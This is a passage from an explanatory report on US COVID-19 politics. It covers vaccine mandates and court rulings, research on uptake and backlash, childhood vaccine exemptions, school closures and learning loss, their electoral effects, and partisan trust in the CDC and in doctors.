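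Policy in 2026 has been less consistent. A senior FDA official blocked Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine, and the agency reversed the decision within days after the company complained publicly. *New kind of flu shot is on the way* (Neergaard, 2026) reported that the FDA approved the vaccine in August for people aged 50 and over. In a trial of 40,000 people, those who got it had 27% fewer cases of flu than those who got a common existing shot. The FDA approved the new season's COVID-19 vaccines the same month with the previous year's restrictions, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA approves new COVID shots*. A federal court ruling made access even more confusing (Deseret News, 2026).

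On 23 September HHS rewrote its advice to clinicians on COVID-19 vaccines. Two days later, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported that the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stalled. CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* reported that in October HHS proposed paying doctors to report health problems that follow vaccination. Doctors can report a problem without showing that a vaccine caused it, so more reports would not by themselves mean more injuries.

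The new rules do not seem to have changed many minds directly. Axios' *Changes to COVID shot guidance didn't sway public* (2025) reports on a late 2025 survey in which 63% of people who had heard about the changes said the changes had not influenced their own decision. In the same survey, 83% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, did not want an updated shot. The vaccine had lost much of its appeal for Democrats too, but the 39-point gap between the parties was larger than in September 2021.

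The gap is even wider over COVID-19 vaccines for children. KFF (2026) found that in January 2026, 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident that these vaccines are safe for children. At least eight in ten people in each party trusted the polio and measles vaccines, so most Republicans had not turned against vaccination in general. But 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were confident in the hepatitis B vaccine, and the gap over flu shots was similar. The administration had recently stopped recommending that all children get these two vaccines.

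## Vaccine mandates and the reaction against them

Most of the partisan gap in vaccination and most of the state bans on mandates existed before President Biden announced the main federal mandates on 9 September 2021. Utah adopted the first ban on 16 March, when many adults could not yet get a vaccination appointment. On 2 April Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, banned "vaccine passports", documents people would show to enter a restaurant or a stadium, saying they would create two classes of citizens. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (Brosi, Tung and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 states that adopted such bans in 2021. All but Michigan did so before Biden's announcement, and 20 of the 22 had Republican governors.

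Republican leaders took a side on mandates while the question was still largely hypothetical, and they were right that mandates were coming. Biden had said in December 2020 that he would not make vaccination mandatory, and in July 2021 his press secretary, Jen Psaki, said that mandates were not the federal government's role. Seven weeks later Biden told unvaccinated Americans that "our patience is wearing thin". This gave people who had distrusted the earlier assurances a good reason to distrust later ones.

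### The federal mandates in court

| Federal mandate | People covered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers with 100 or more workers: vaccination or weekly tests | About 84 million workers | The Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January 2022 and the government withdrew it that month |
| Health facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money | About 17 million workers | The Supreme Court let it take effect on 13 January 2022; it ended in August 2023 |
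| Federal employees and contractors | Over 2 million employees, and millions more at contractors | Lower courts blocked most of it; Biden ended it in May 2023 |
| Armed forces | About 2 million service members | Congress ordered its repeal in December 2022 and the Pentagon rescinded it in January 2023 |

The rule for large employers was less strict than its critics often implied. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), employers could let workers wear a mask and take a weekly test instead of getting vaccinated. In NFIB v. OSHA, six of the nine Supreme Court justices still held that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work, had probably exceeded its powers. The majority reasoned that COVID-19 was not mainly a workplace danger, because people could catch it anywhere.

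On the same day, in Biden v. Missouri, the Court voted 5 to 4 to let the health-worker rule take effect. CBS News reported that the rule had medical and religious exemptions but no testing option. The majority found that it fell within a law allowing the health secretary to protect patients in facilities the government pays for. Hospitals had long required staff to have other vaccines. Howe notes in *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement for large workplaces but green-lights vaccine mandate* that COVID-19 cases and hospitalizations were at a record high that week.

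The 2022 cases concerned only what Congress had authorized two federal agencies to do, not whether government may compel vaccination at all. The Supreme Court had settled that question for the states in 1905, in Jacobson v. Massachusetts, when it upheld a five-dollar fine for refusing a smallpox vaccine. In 1922 it accepted vaccination as a condition of attending school.

Military mandates had an even older precedent. George Washington had his troops inoculated against smallpox in 1777. The Pentagon ordered COVID-19 vaccination in August 2021 and later discharged more than 8,000 service members who refused. Republicans in Congress made repeal a condition of passing the annual defence bill, and the Senate approved the bill 83 to 11, so most Democrats accepted the repeal too. In January 2025 Trump ordered the military to offer reinstatement with back pay to those it had discharged.

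### Whether mandates raised vaccination

Between 5 August and 21 September 2021, Canada's ten provinces each announced that people would have to show a vaccine certificate to enter restaurants, bars and similar places. Because the dates differed, economists could compare provinces that had announced a certificate with those that had not yet done so. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Weekly first doses rose by about 66% after an announcement, according to *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review of such studies by Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung (2023).

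The 66% rise in weekly doses started from a low base, because few people were still getting a first dose by then. The same economists estimate that by the end of October the certificates had added about 979,000 first doses, or 2.9% of everyone eligible, in a country where over 80% had already had one. In Saskatchewan the gain was 5 percentage points, or about a quarter of the people who were still unvaccinated.

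France, Italy and Germany introduced certificates nationally, so the economists could not compare regions with and without them. They instead projected each country's earlier trend forward and estimated gains of 8 points in France, 12 in Italy and 4.7 in Germany. The review *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* found similar estimates from other methods. The German figure is the least certain, because Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung include an analysis that detected no effect in Germany or Denmark.

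American results look very different. In a 2024 PNAS paper, Stephen Rains and Adam Richards examined 19 states that had mandated vaccination for particular groups, such as state employees. They found no significant change in weekly vaccination between the two months before each mandate took effect and the two months after. They acknowledged that they had too little data to detect a small effect, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*.

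The mandates should have had only a small effect on statewide vaccination rates, because they covered few people. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* found that state mandates raised the share of health workers who were vaccinated by 2.9 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline between 84% and 88%. Fewer than one in ten American adults are health workers, so even the larger estimate would add only about half a point to a state's overall rate.

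The date a study measures from probably matters as well. In Canada, vaccinations rose when a province announced its certificate, and the economists found no further rise when the rule took effect. The increase among American health workers also came in the first four weeks after the announcement. A comparison centred on the day a mandate took effect would count some of those vaccinations in the "before" period and make the mandate look weaker than it was.

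Some American cities applied vaccine mandates to restaurant customers, as Canada had, but people could easily avoid them by eating in the next town. Pharmacy Times' *US Vaccine Mandates During COVID-19 Did Not Raise Vaccination Rates* reports that a study of these cities found no consistent rise in vaccination. *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes*, a summary of the same research from the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, adds that New York City fired 1,430 city workers for refusing the vaccine.

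Certificates that covered most adults and were hard to avoid raised vaccination by a few percentage points in Canada and probably by more in France and Italy. The narrower American mandates raised vaccination among the people they covered but made little difference to the overall rate. Even so, the political argument over mandates was at least as bitter in the United States as in those three countries.

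Part of the reason may be what people got in return for being vaccinated. *More Convergence on Coercion* (Attwell and Hannah, 2026) points out that many governments used mandates to reopen their economies, giving vaccinated people back freedoms that everyone had lost. By September 2021 most American restaurants and offices had been open for months, particularly in Republican states, so a mandate there could only take freedoms away.

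### The case for mandates

Defenders of mandates mostly argue that the mandates saved lives. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, another review, cites estimates that without certificates there would have been 3,979 more deaths in France, 1,331 in Italy and 1,133 in Germany. France would also have had about 32,000 more hospital admissions, leaving fewer beds that winter for people with other illnesses. The researchers who made these estimates warned that their analysis could not establish cause.

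Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung describe a study of US colleges that required vaccination in autumn 2021. The surrounding counties had 339 fewer new cases and about five fewer deaths per 100,000 residents than counties whose colleges had no such rule. The researchers compared counties before and after term began, so lasting differences between them cannot explain the result, but colleges with mandates may also have kept other precautions.

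Christopher Ruhm, an economist at the University of Virginia, analyzed state-level data from 2020 to 2022. HealthDay's *State-Level COVID-19 Restrictions Helped Save Lives* (2024) reports that he found vaccine mandates were associated with fewer excess deaths, and bans on mandates with more. This is weaker evidence because states that adopted mandates already had more vaccinated residents, and narrow mandates that barely changed a state's vaccination rate seem unlikely to have greatly changed its death rate.

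The argument that mandates protect other people was strongest for hospital and nursing home staff, who work close to frail patients. It weakened for everyone else once the Omicron variant began infecting large numbers of vaccinated people in December 2021. Attwell and Hannah cite research on nine European countries whose governments had overstated how well certificates would stop the virus from spreading. Critics also never got a convincing explanation of why American federal rules gave no credit for immunity from a past infection when the European Union's certificate did.

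### Whether compulsion produced resistance

Psychologists call the urge to resist when people feel that someone is taking a choice away from them reactance. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, looked for it in Germany by surveying the same 2,018 people in spring 2020, autumn 2020 and May 2021. Each time, they asked how far people would agree to be vaccinated if it were voluntary, and if the government required and enforced it.

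Only 3.3% of respondents opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, but 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination in all three. Three-quarters of the second group said in at least one survey that they were willing to get vaccinated voluntarily, so their main objection was to compulsion. Age, education and similar characteristics explained very little of who was consistently opposed. Trust in public institutions, belief that the vaccines worked and the feeling that a mandate restricts freedom explained much more.

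This does not mean that a mandate would have reduced vaccination, because Schmelz and Bowles asked people whether they would be content with a compulsory vaccine, not whether they would get one. They also calculated that by late July 2021 a mandate would have put off few of the people still unvaccinated, because most of those willing to be vaccinated only if it was voluntary had already had their doses. They worried more about whether this vaccinated group would come back for boosters.

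*The unintended consequences of COVID-19 vaccine policy* (Bardosh, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2022) made a broader argument against mandates, that they and vaccine passports could entrench distrust, divide societies and reduce uptake of other vaccines. *COVID vaccine mandates in Canada were a mistake* (Bardosh, 2022) counts twelve possible harms. The paper presented them as hypotheses supported by earlier research and did not measure whether mandates had caused any of them. Some events fit the argument. According to *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue*, for example, Austria passed a mandate for all adults and then withdrew it as the country grew more divided over it.

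Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung's review is the most direct reply to Bardosh and colleagues. In studies collected up to October 2022, it found little sign that mandates, passports or payments reduced COVID-19 vaccination in the population as a whole, although they did not sway people who were strongly opposed. The review mostly covers short-term effects on COVID-19 vaccination, so it provides little evidence about trust or about other vaccines several years later, where Bardosh and colleagues expected much of the damage.

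Experiments have found that mandates can both raise and lower people's willingness to get vaccinated. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) found that in Germany and the United States, anger at a COVID-19 mandate could make people less willing to get a flu vaccine. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* found that Americans were more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine when work, school or travel required it. In one of its experiments, people prone to reactance felt less moral obligation to get vaccinated under a requirement, but it influenced them as much as it did others. These results are compatible because people can obey a rule, resent it, and then refuse the next thing officials ask of them. In interviews for *A Psychosocial Critique of the Consequences of the COVID-19 Pandemic*,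 British care home staff described this kind of resistance to the flu vaccine after a COVID-19 mandate.

Rains and Richards reported the same pattern across the United States, with lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines in states with mandates than in states that had banned them, but their result depends on a single adjustment. Fitzgerald (2024) reanalyzed their data in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up* and found that the result came from comparing states with the same COVID-19 vaccination rate. If mandates raise that rate, a mandate state that only matches a ban state probably had more reluctant residents to begin with, who would be expected to get fewer flu shots too. Without the adjustment, uptake of both boosters and flu vaccines was higher in mandate states. Fitzgerald doesn't attribute the higher uptake to mandates, since the states differ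 in many other ways, but the original finding can't be used as evidence of a backlash.

Brosi and colleagues studied what happened when states banned mandates, comparing counties in those states with counties across the border. After governors imposed bans by executive order, weekly first doses among people under 65 rose by about 38% to 44% more than in the neighbouring counties over the next eight weeks. The rise was largest where more people had been hesitant. Brosi and colleagues conclude that the orders reassured people that the choice was theirs.

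Bans that legislatures passed had no such effect, and neither did all the bans taken together. The two kinds of ban differed in timing as well as wording. Most of the executive orders came in April and May 2021, while vaccines were still becoming available to all adults, and Florida opened vaccination to every adult three days after DeSantis signed his order. The study adjusts for other vaccine policies but may not have captured all of them.

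### The spread to childhood vaccines

School vaccine requirements were not much of a party issue before the pandemic. The few states that excused children only for medical reasons included heavily Republican Mississippi and West Virginia, as well as New York and California. Mello (2022) reviews evidence that school requirements raise vaccination and reduce outbreaks, and that states which removed religious or personal exemptions have higher vaccination rates.

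In 2019, 79% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that healthy children should have to be vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella to attend public school. By 2023, Republican support had fallen to 57% while Democratic support had barely changed, at 85%, so the partisan gap grew from 7 points to 28. Most Republicans still trusted the measles vaccine in KFF's January 2026 poll, so many must accept the vaccine but reject the requirement. This suggests that the argument over COVID-19 mandates did more to change their view than any new doubt about measles shots. Polls cannot show whether people were reacting to the mandates themselves or to two years of Republican leaders attacking them.

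State politicians had begun to take more interest in vaccines before COVID-19. According to the *2023 2024 State Legislative Sessions Report* (2024) from AIM, an association of immunization officials, legislators used to introduce 10 to 20 vaccine bills a year, but introduced more than 300 in 2019, 809 in 2021 and 690 in 2023. These totals include bills that favour vaccination. Nearly one in ten of the antivaccine bills in a dataset described in CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests* became law. CIDRAP attributes the increase partly to Republican legislators trying to please constituents who care about medical freedom, which fits Zaller's point that leaders often anticipate what their voters want.

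More parents are also opting out. According to the CDC, 2.5% of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one required vaccine in the 2019–20 school year, and a record 3.6% did in 2024–25. Over the same period, measles vaccination among kindergartners fell from about 95%, roughly the level that prevents outbreaks, to 92.5%. Exemption rates vary widely by state, and in Idaho more than 15% of kindergartners had one. The country recorded more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years.

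On 3 September 2025 DeSantis and Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced that they wanted to end every vaccine mandate in the state, including those for schools. Ladapo compared the requirements to slavery. Trump gave Republicans a contrary cue two days later, telling reporters that some vaccines simply work and that people should take them. Florida parents could already claim a religious exemption by signing a form, and about one in twenty kindergarten children had an exemption, so the plan would mainly affect families who had vaccinated because the school asked them to. Ladapo's department could drop only four requirements on its own: hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis. The requirements for measles, polio and several other diseases are in a state statute, so ending them requires a vote of the legislature.

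## Prolonged school closures

Most of the people who rejected official advice on masks, drugs and vaccines were Republicans. Critics of the Democrats more often bring up school closures. Schools in many Democratic cities taught online for most of the 2020–21 school year, and critics argue that people who prided themselves on following the science kept schools closed long after the science supported opening them.

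At first, large majorities in both parties supported closing schools, which seemed prudent because doctors knew that children spread flu easily. Ohio's Mike DeWine, a Republican, ordered the first statewide closure, and governors of both parties followed within two weeks. Education Next's *Parents Punish Schools That Stayed Physically Closed During the Pandemic* reports that nearly all school buildings stayed shut for the rest of that school year.

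### Trump's demand in July 2020

On 6 July 2020 Trump wrote on Twitter, "SCHOOLS MUST OPEN IN THE FALL!!!" Two days later he threatened to cut federal funding for schools that stayed closed and complained that the CDC's reopening guidelines were too tough and expensive.

He had some expert support. In late June the American Academy of Pediatrics had urged districts to aim to have students physically present, because months at home carried risks too. But on 10 July the academy issued a joint statement with the two largest teachers' unions, saying that health experts should decide when to open and that schools would need much more money. Three days later, Los Angeles and San Diego announced that they would start the year online. By the end of July the American Federation of Teachers had said it would support local strikes, as a last resort, over unsafe reopening.

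Trump was only part of the reason for this caution. Daily cases roughly tripled between early June and mid-July, which gave a superintendent who had planned to open good reason to reconsider. But Trump publicly backed reopening four months before an election, so a Democratic official who favoured it now risked seeming to take his side. The academy's June advice also complicates the charge that Democrats deferred too much to experts, because experts disagreed that summer and the children's doctors had leaned towards opening.

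### Party, unions and infection rates

By the end of July 2020, a Brookings analysis had found a strong relationship between school districts' reopening plans and Trump's share of the 2016 vote, but no relationship between the plans and new cases per head in the districts' counties (quoted in Goddard, 2020, *School Reopening Plans Linked to Politics Not Public Health*).

*Politics, Markets, and Pandemics* (Hartney and Finger, 2021) examined how school districts actually began the autumn. It covered nearly 10,000 districts, according to Hartney and Finger's summary in Education Next, *Remote or In-Person Reopening Decisions Are Linked to Trump 2016 Vote Share*. Trump's vote share again strongly predicted in-person teaching, and the severity of the local outbreak had little or no effect, even after the study adjusted for state policy, race, affluence and how urban the area was. Education Week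 (2020) reported that a district with 20 cases per 10,000 residents was only 1 percentage point more likely to open remotely than a district with none.

Districts with stronger unions were also more likely to stay remote. Hartney and Finger mostly used district size as a crude proxy for union strength, but they got the same result in about 1,500 districts where they knew whether teachers bargained collectively. Unions can't be the whole explanation. Virginia did not allow public employees to bargain collectively until May 2021, yet its schools offered full in-person teaching for only 9% of the year on average. That was the lowest figure among 12 states in research cited in *Partisanship, Race, Markets, and Public Health* (Schueler, Miller and Reynolds, 2023).

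*Assessing School District Decision-Making* (Christian, Jacob and Singleton, 2022), which followed more than 600 Ohio districts week by week, found a larger role for infection rates. When a district was teaching in person, one more case per 1,000 students and staff made it 2.3 percentage points less likely to do so the following week. This effect was strongest at the start of the year and had vanished by late March, which is consistent with officials learning how much schools spread the virus. Jacob told Chalkbeat (*More than politics*, 2022) that district leaders "were acting like rational decision-makers facing uncertainty".

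These results are compatible because Hartney and Finger explain how districts started the year, while Christian and colleagues explain when they changed course. The weekly analysis also leaves out the 127 Ohio districts that were always in person and the 79 that never were, and party better predicted which districts those would be. Education Next's *Covid-19 Hit Hardest at the Most Vulnerable. So did School Closures* reports that over the whole year, districts with high case rates averaged 48 days of virtual schooling and districts with low rates averaged 51, so local infections cannot explain much of the difference between places.

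We can't infer a district's motives from its politics, however. Christian and colleagues point out that Democratic districts may have placed less value on classroom teaching, or may have expected reopening to cause far more illness. The second explanation fits surveys from April 2020, when Democrats already expected many more infections than Republicans did.

Black and Hispanic students had less access to in-person teaching than white students, even in studies that adjusted for party and infection rates. Schueler and colleagues cite national research showing that in autumn 2020 a community's partisanship predicted remote teaching about twice as strongly as its racial composition did. By February 2021 the two were equally strong predictors, because the influence of party had shrunk.

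### Infections avoided and learning lost

The evidence on whether open schools spread the virus is mixed. Christian and colleagues cite a study of Texas in which reopening led to 12% more cases and 17% more deaths, another that found a lasting link only where the virus was already fairly common, and two inconclusive studies. So caution in a city with a severe outbreak was defensible, particularly before teachers could get vaccinated. A full year of remote teaching is much harder to defend in places where infections were sometimes low. *US COVID-19 school closure was not cost-effective, but other measures were* (2024) compares closures unfavourably with the other precautions of the period.

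The evidence on learning is better. *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic* (Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues, 2022) used the test scores of 2.1 million students in 10,000 schools to compare progress during the pandemic with normal progress. Students whose schools were open for nearly all of 2020–21 lost about a fifth of a typical year's learning in math, and students who were remote for most of that year lost about half.

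Poorer children lost the most. Goldhaber and colleagues found that in mostly remote districts, math achievement fell by 0.46 standard deviations in high-poverty schools and by 0.30 in low-poverty ones. A loss of 0.46 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 32nd percentile. Where schools stayed in person, the math gap between high- and low-poverty schools did not widen, although the published version of the study found that the reading gap did. Remote districts may have differed in other ways, such as how many families had lost jobs or relatives, but those differences are unlikely to explain why the math gap stayed the same only where schools were open.

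Many of the families who lost most therefore lived in places run by Democrats, who say they put those families first, and this is the strongest part of the case against the party.

### Declines that closures do not explain

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples students in every state, shows how scores changed nationally.

| Test | Change from 2019 to 2022 | Change from 2022 to 2024 |
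|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade math | Down 5 points | Up 2 points |
| Eighth-grade math | Down 8 points | No significant change |
| Fourth-grade reading | Down 3 points | Down 2 points |
| Eighth-grade reading | Down 3 points | Down 2 points |

Reading scores kept falling after 2022, when schools everywhere were open. States that reopened early also had large losses. Florida ordered its schools to open in August 2020 and California was among the last states to reopen, but between 2019 and 2022 eighth-grade math scores fell by eight points in Florida and six in California. State averages are imprecise evidence because districts within a state varied so much, and Goldhaber and colleagues' comparison of schools deserves more weight. Still, Florida's losses suggest that closures don't explain the whole national decline.

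Democratic states were ahead of Republican states in eighth-grade math in 2019 but well behind them by 2024, according to Education Next's *Red States Have Seen Less Learning Loss*. The article suggests school closures as the most likely reason but does not rule out others. Some of the divergence came after 2022, when scores partly recovered in Republican states and kept falling in Democratic ones. That part must reflect either delayed effects of closures or something the states did later.

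The 2026 Education Scorecard, from researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth, dates the start of the decline to 2013, well before the pandemic, according to the National Governors Association's *New Research Confirms What Governors Know*. Thomas Kane, who also worked on the study of remote teaching, called the pandemic "the mudslide that followed seven years of erosion", as quoted by the Harvard Graduate School of Education. He blames the earlier decline on weaker test-based accountability and on social media.

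Hough (2026) reports that math scores have been recovering but that students are still almost half a grade behind in reading. Reading scores rose in only five states and Washington, D.C., from 2022 to 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most students lag half a grade behind in reading scores* (2026). Many children also got out of the habit of going to school. In 2024–25, 23% of students were chronically absent, up from 15% before the pandemic, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education.

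### The electoral cost

In November 2021 the Republican Glenn Youngkin won the governorship of Virginia by about two points, a year after Trump had lost the state by ten. Youngkin had campaigned against school closures, and many commentators concluded, with little direct evidence, that closures had won him the election. The Washington Times (2021) noted that the exit polls did not ask about closures, and The New Republic pointed out that this explanation relied heavily on a focus group of 18 voters.

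Michael Hartney, who co-wrote the reopening study, then tested the idea. Chalkbeat's *Did school closures help Youngkin win in Virginia* (2021) reports that, after adjustment for race and Trump's vote, Youngkin improved on Trump's result by 0.8 points more in districts that had fully opened for less than a month. Even if all those votes had come from his opponent, doubling the effect on the margin, they would not have decided the election. Districts that closed schools may also have imposed other precautions that annoyed voters.

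*What Explains the Virginia Republican Surge in 2021* (Malmberg and Highton, 2023) compared county results in the 2017 and 2021 governor's races. Republicans gained about ten points in the average county, and local infections, unemployment and education issues did not explain why they gained more in some counties than in others. Turnout rose most in Republican counties. Virginia also usually votes against the president's party in the year after a presidential election.

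Both analyses could miss a statewide effect. A parent whose school opened on time might still have voted against Democrats after hearing about closures elsewhere, and in one poll voters trusted Youngkin more than his opponent on schools by 12 points. Virginia's Democratic legislature had already passed a law requiring schools to offer in-person teaching from autumn 2021, so voters who were angry in November about closures were reacting to the previous school year.

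San Francisco provides a clearer case of voters punishing officials. In February 2022, voters there removed three school board members, each by more than two to one. Most of the city's middle and high school students had stayed at home until August 2021, while the board spent time on a plan to rename 44 schools. Voters were also angry about changes to admissions at a selective high school and about one member's old posts on Asian Americans, so it is unclear from the result how much closures contributed. London Breed, the city's Democratic mayor, supported the recall and chose the replacements, so the recall did not shift power from one party to the other.

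National polls show that Democrats lost ground on education for a while. Education Week (2022) reported that their lead over Republicans on the issue fell to single digits in 2021 and 2022, but confidence in Republicans stayed in the mid-30s, as it had for two decades. According to Chalkbeat (2025), the parties briefly tied in one long-running series in late 2021 or early 2022, and Democrats then regained a lead of at least ten points before the 2024 election. Other pollsters found a small Republican lead as late as February 2025. Education Next's *Which Party Really Has the Edge on Education* attributes part of the disagreement to wording, since asking which party people trust gives different results from asking which party they have confidence in. None of these polls separates the effect of closures from that of the simultaneous arguments over race and gender in schools.

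Hartney and a co-author had warned in City Journal that further closures could be devastating for Democrats in the 2022 midterms. Schools mostly stayed open, so the elections did not quite test that prediction, but the results fit poorly with the idea that voters were still angry about earlier closures. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, complained that voters in Michigan, New York and California elected Democratic governors despite long spells of remote schooling. New York is a poor test, because Kathy Hochul had become governor only in August 2021. Ron DeSantis won Florida by 19 points after ordering schools to open. The order may have helped him, but voters generally favored sitting governors that year.

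School board elections changed for a time. In April 2022, incumbents in 141 districts across three states lost at nearly twice the usual rate, according to Ballotpedia's *How COVID, race, and gender affected the April 5 school board races*, which covered only districts where candidates took a stand on those issues. A study of about 500 large districts, described by Brookings, found modestly higher turnout and fewer uncontested seats after the pandemic began. *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) reports that Democrats had won back control of Congress by November 2026, so any national penalty for them was temporary.

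Some parents had responded sooner by leaving the public school system. Public schools enrolled 1.2 million fewer students in autumn 2020 than a year earlier, a 3% drop and the largest in the country's history, according to Public Health Post's *How COVID-19 Affected U.S. Public School Enrollments*.

### Why many districts reopened slowly

Several prominent figures on the cautious side called for open schools. Fauci said in November 2020 that the country should close the bars and keep the schools open, and in December Biden promised to reopen most schools within his first 100 days. In February 2021, however, Biden's press secretary said that teaching in person one day a week would count as reopening, and Biden corrected this. Critics suspected the teachers' unions of influencing the administration, especially after learning that the CDC had consulted them on its guidance.

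By December 2020, opposition to reopening schools had become an identity marker for some activists. That month, the Chicago Teachers Union posted that the push to reopen was "rooted in sexism, racism and misogyny", and later deleted the post. A teacher who wanted to go back then had to disagree with colleagues about sexism and racism as well as safety.

Many parents weren't pressing for change either. In a University of Southern California survey from January 2021, reported by The New Republic, 75% of parents said their child was getting the kind of teaching they wanted. Some had probably adjusted their wishes to what their district offered, but a school board that listened to those parents would have felt little urgency. Among Biden voters, though, parents of school-age children were much more likely to oppose lockdowns than people without school-age children, according to YouGov.

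Long-standing union power, measured by the length of the bargaining agreement, was also associated with later reopening in a study described by Brookings, but unions' short-term protests made little difference. Districts also copied their neighbours. In Ohio, a district was slightly more likely to open when more of the districts within 20 miles were open, so a cautious district surrounded by other cautious districts faced little pressure to reopen.

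The harm from opening schools was also visible much sooner than the harm from keeping them closed. Ohio published each district's cases every week and local media reported them, so an official who opened a school could face a bad headline within days. Math scores took a year or more to reach officials who kept schools closed. States had cancelled their spring 2020 tests, and the first national results to cover the closures came out in autumn 2022.

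By February 2021, a month after Trump left office, partisanship had become a weaker predictor of remote teaching. This would be consistent with Democrats having reacted partly to him, but teachers were also starting to get vaccinated and the winter wave was receding. Republicans had good reason to keep raising the issue. In April 2022, with schools open almost everywhere, the Republican National Committee told parents who wanted in-person education to vote Republican, noting that Republicans led 19 of the 20 states that had offered the most in-person teaching (RNC's *A lesson for Democrats on schools*, 2022). By then, a Democrat who admitted that closures had lasted too long would have given Republicans a quotation to use in advertisements without getting any classrooms reopened.

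## Loss of trust in public health agencies

The share of Americans who told Gallup that the CDC was doing an excellent or good job fell from 64% in 2019 to 26% in September 2026, the lowest figure on record, according to *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026). Republicans' ratings fell sharply between 2019 and 2021, while Democrats' did so after Trump returned to office in 2025 and put Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in charge of federal health policy.

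### Trust by party since 2020

At the start of the pandemic in 2020, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC (KFF, 2026). By that September, only 60% of Republicans did, according to KFF. Trump was president throughout those months, so the drop can't have been a reaction to a Democrat taking over the agency. The share of Republicans who rated the CDC's performance positively in Gallup's polls fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, and Gallup (2021) reported that the CDC's rating had fallen more than that of any other agency in its poll.

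Scientists in general lost less trust. In April 2020, 85% of Republicans were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026). That share fell to 63% by December 2021 and was 65% in October 2025. Among Democrats, it stayed close to 90% throughout, apart from a dip to 86% in 2023.

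Democrats' trust in the CDC has fallen steeply since 2023. The table uses polls by KFF and Gallup, and *One Year In* (2026) by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. KFF's April 2025 figures are from WYDaily (2025), and Gallup's 2025 figures are from Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025).

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
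|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the CDC on vaccines (KFF) | September 2023 | 88% | 40% | 48 |
| Trust the CDC on vaccines (KFF) | April 2025 | 70% | 51% | 19 |
| Trust the CDC on vaccines (KFF) | January 2026 | 55% | 43% | 12 |
| CDC is doing an excellent or good job (Gallup) | 2024 | 65% | 19% | 46 |
| CDC is doing an excellent or good job (Gallup) | 2025 | 34% | 29% | 5 |
| CDC is doing an excellent or good job (Gallup) | September 2026 | 20% | 32% | 12 (Republicans higher) |
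| Trust the CDC's health recommendations (Harvard) | March 2025 | 92% | 63% | 29 |
| Trust the CDC's health recommendations (Harvard) | March 2026 | 34% | 67% | 33 (Republicans higher) |

All three series show a large fall among Democrats, but they differ on where it ended. Gallup's figures may be so low because someone can think the CDC is badly run and still believe what it says about measles. Gallup also put its CDC question to only about 600 people, so its party figures could easily be off by several points. In the Harvard poll, the question about the CDC came after two openly political ones, about the periods before and during Trump's administration. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that this order makes partisan answers more likely (Grabenstein, 2026, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health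 recommendations*). In summer 2026, KFF (2026) asked about health information in general and found that 58% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans trusted the CDC.

Zaller's theory predicts that the parties' best-informed supporters will differ most, and Pew's figures fit this fairly well. Among college graduates, 56% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in scientists, a gap of 41 points. Among people without a degree the gap was 24 points. (A degree is only a rough sign of how closely someone follows politics.)

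### Doctors and hospitals

The share of adults with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, according to *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024). The data came from 24 rounds of an internet survey with 443,455 participants, and trust fell in every age group, race and income bracket examined.

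This drop is less severe than it sounds, because "a lot" was the highest of four answers and most people who stopped giving it seem to have moved down only one step. In the two 2023 survey rounds studied most closely, 42% of participants trusted doctors and hospitals a lot, 47% trusted them some, and under 3% did not trust them at all. The question also changed in August 2022, from how much people trusted doctors and hospitals to handle the coronavirus outbreak to how much they trusted them to do what is right in general.

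Perlis and colleagues did not publish a trend by party, but their counts for 2023 imply that about 51% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans had a lot of trust. That 12-point gap is far smaller than the gap in trust in the CDC at the time. When they asked 200 of the least trusting participants for their reasons, the most common answers were that doctors put money before patients (35%) and that care was poor or negligent (27.5%). Only 13.5% mentioned outside influences and agendas. Much of this distrust may have had little to do with pandemic policy.

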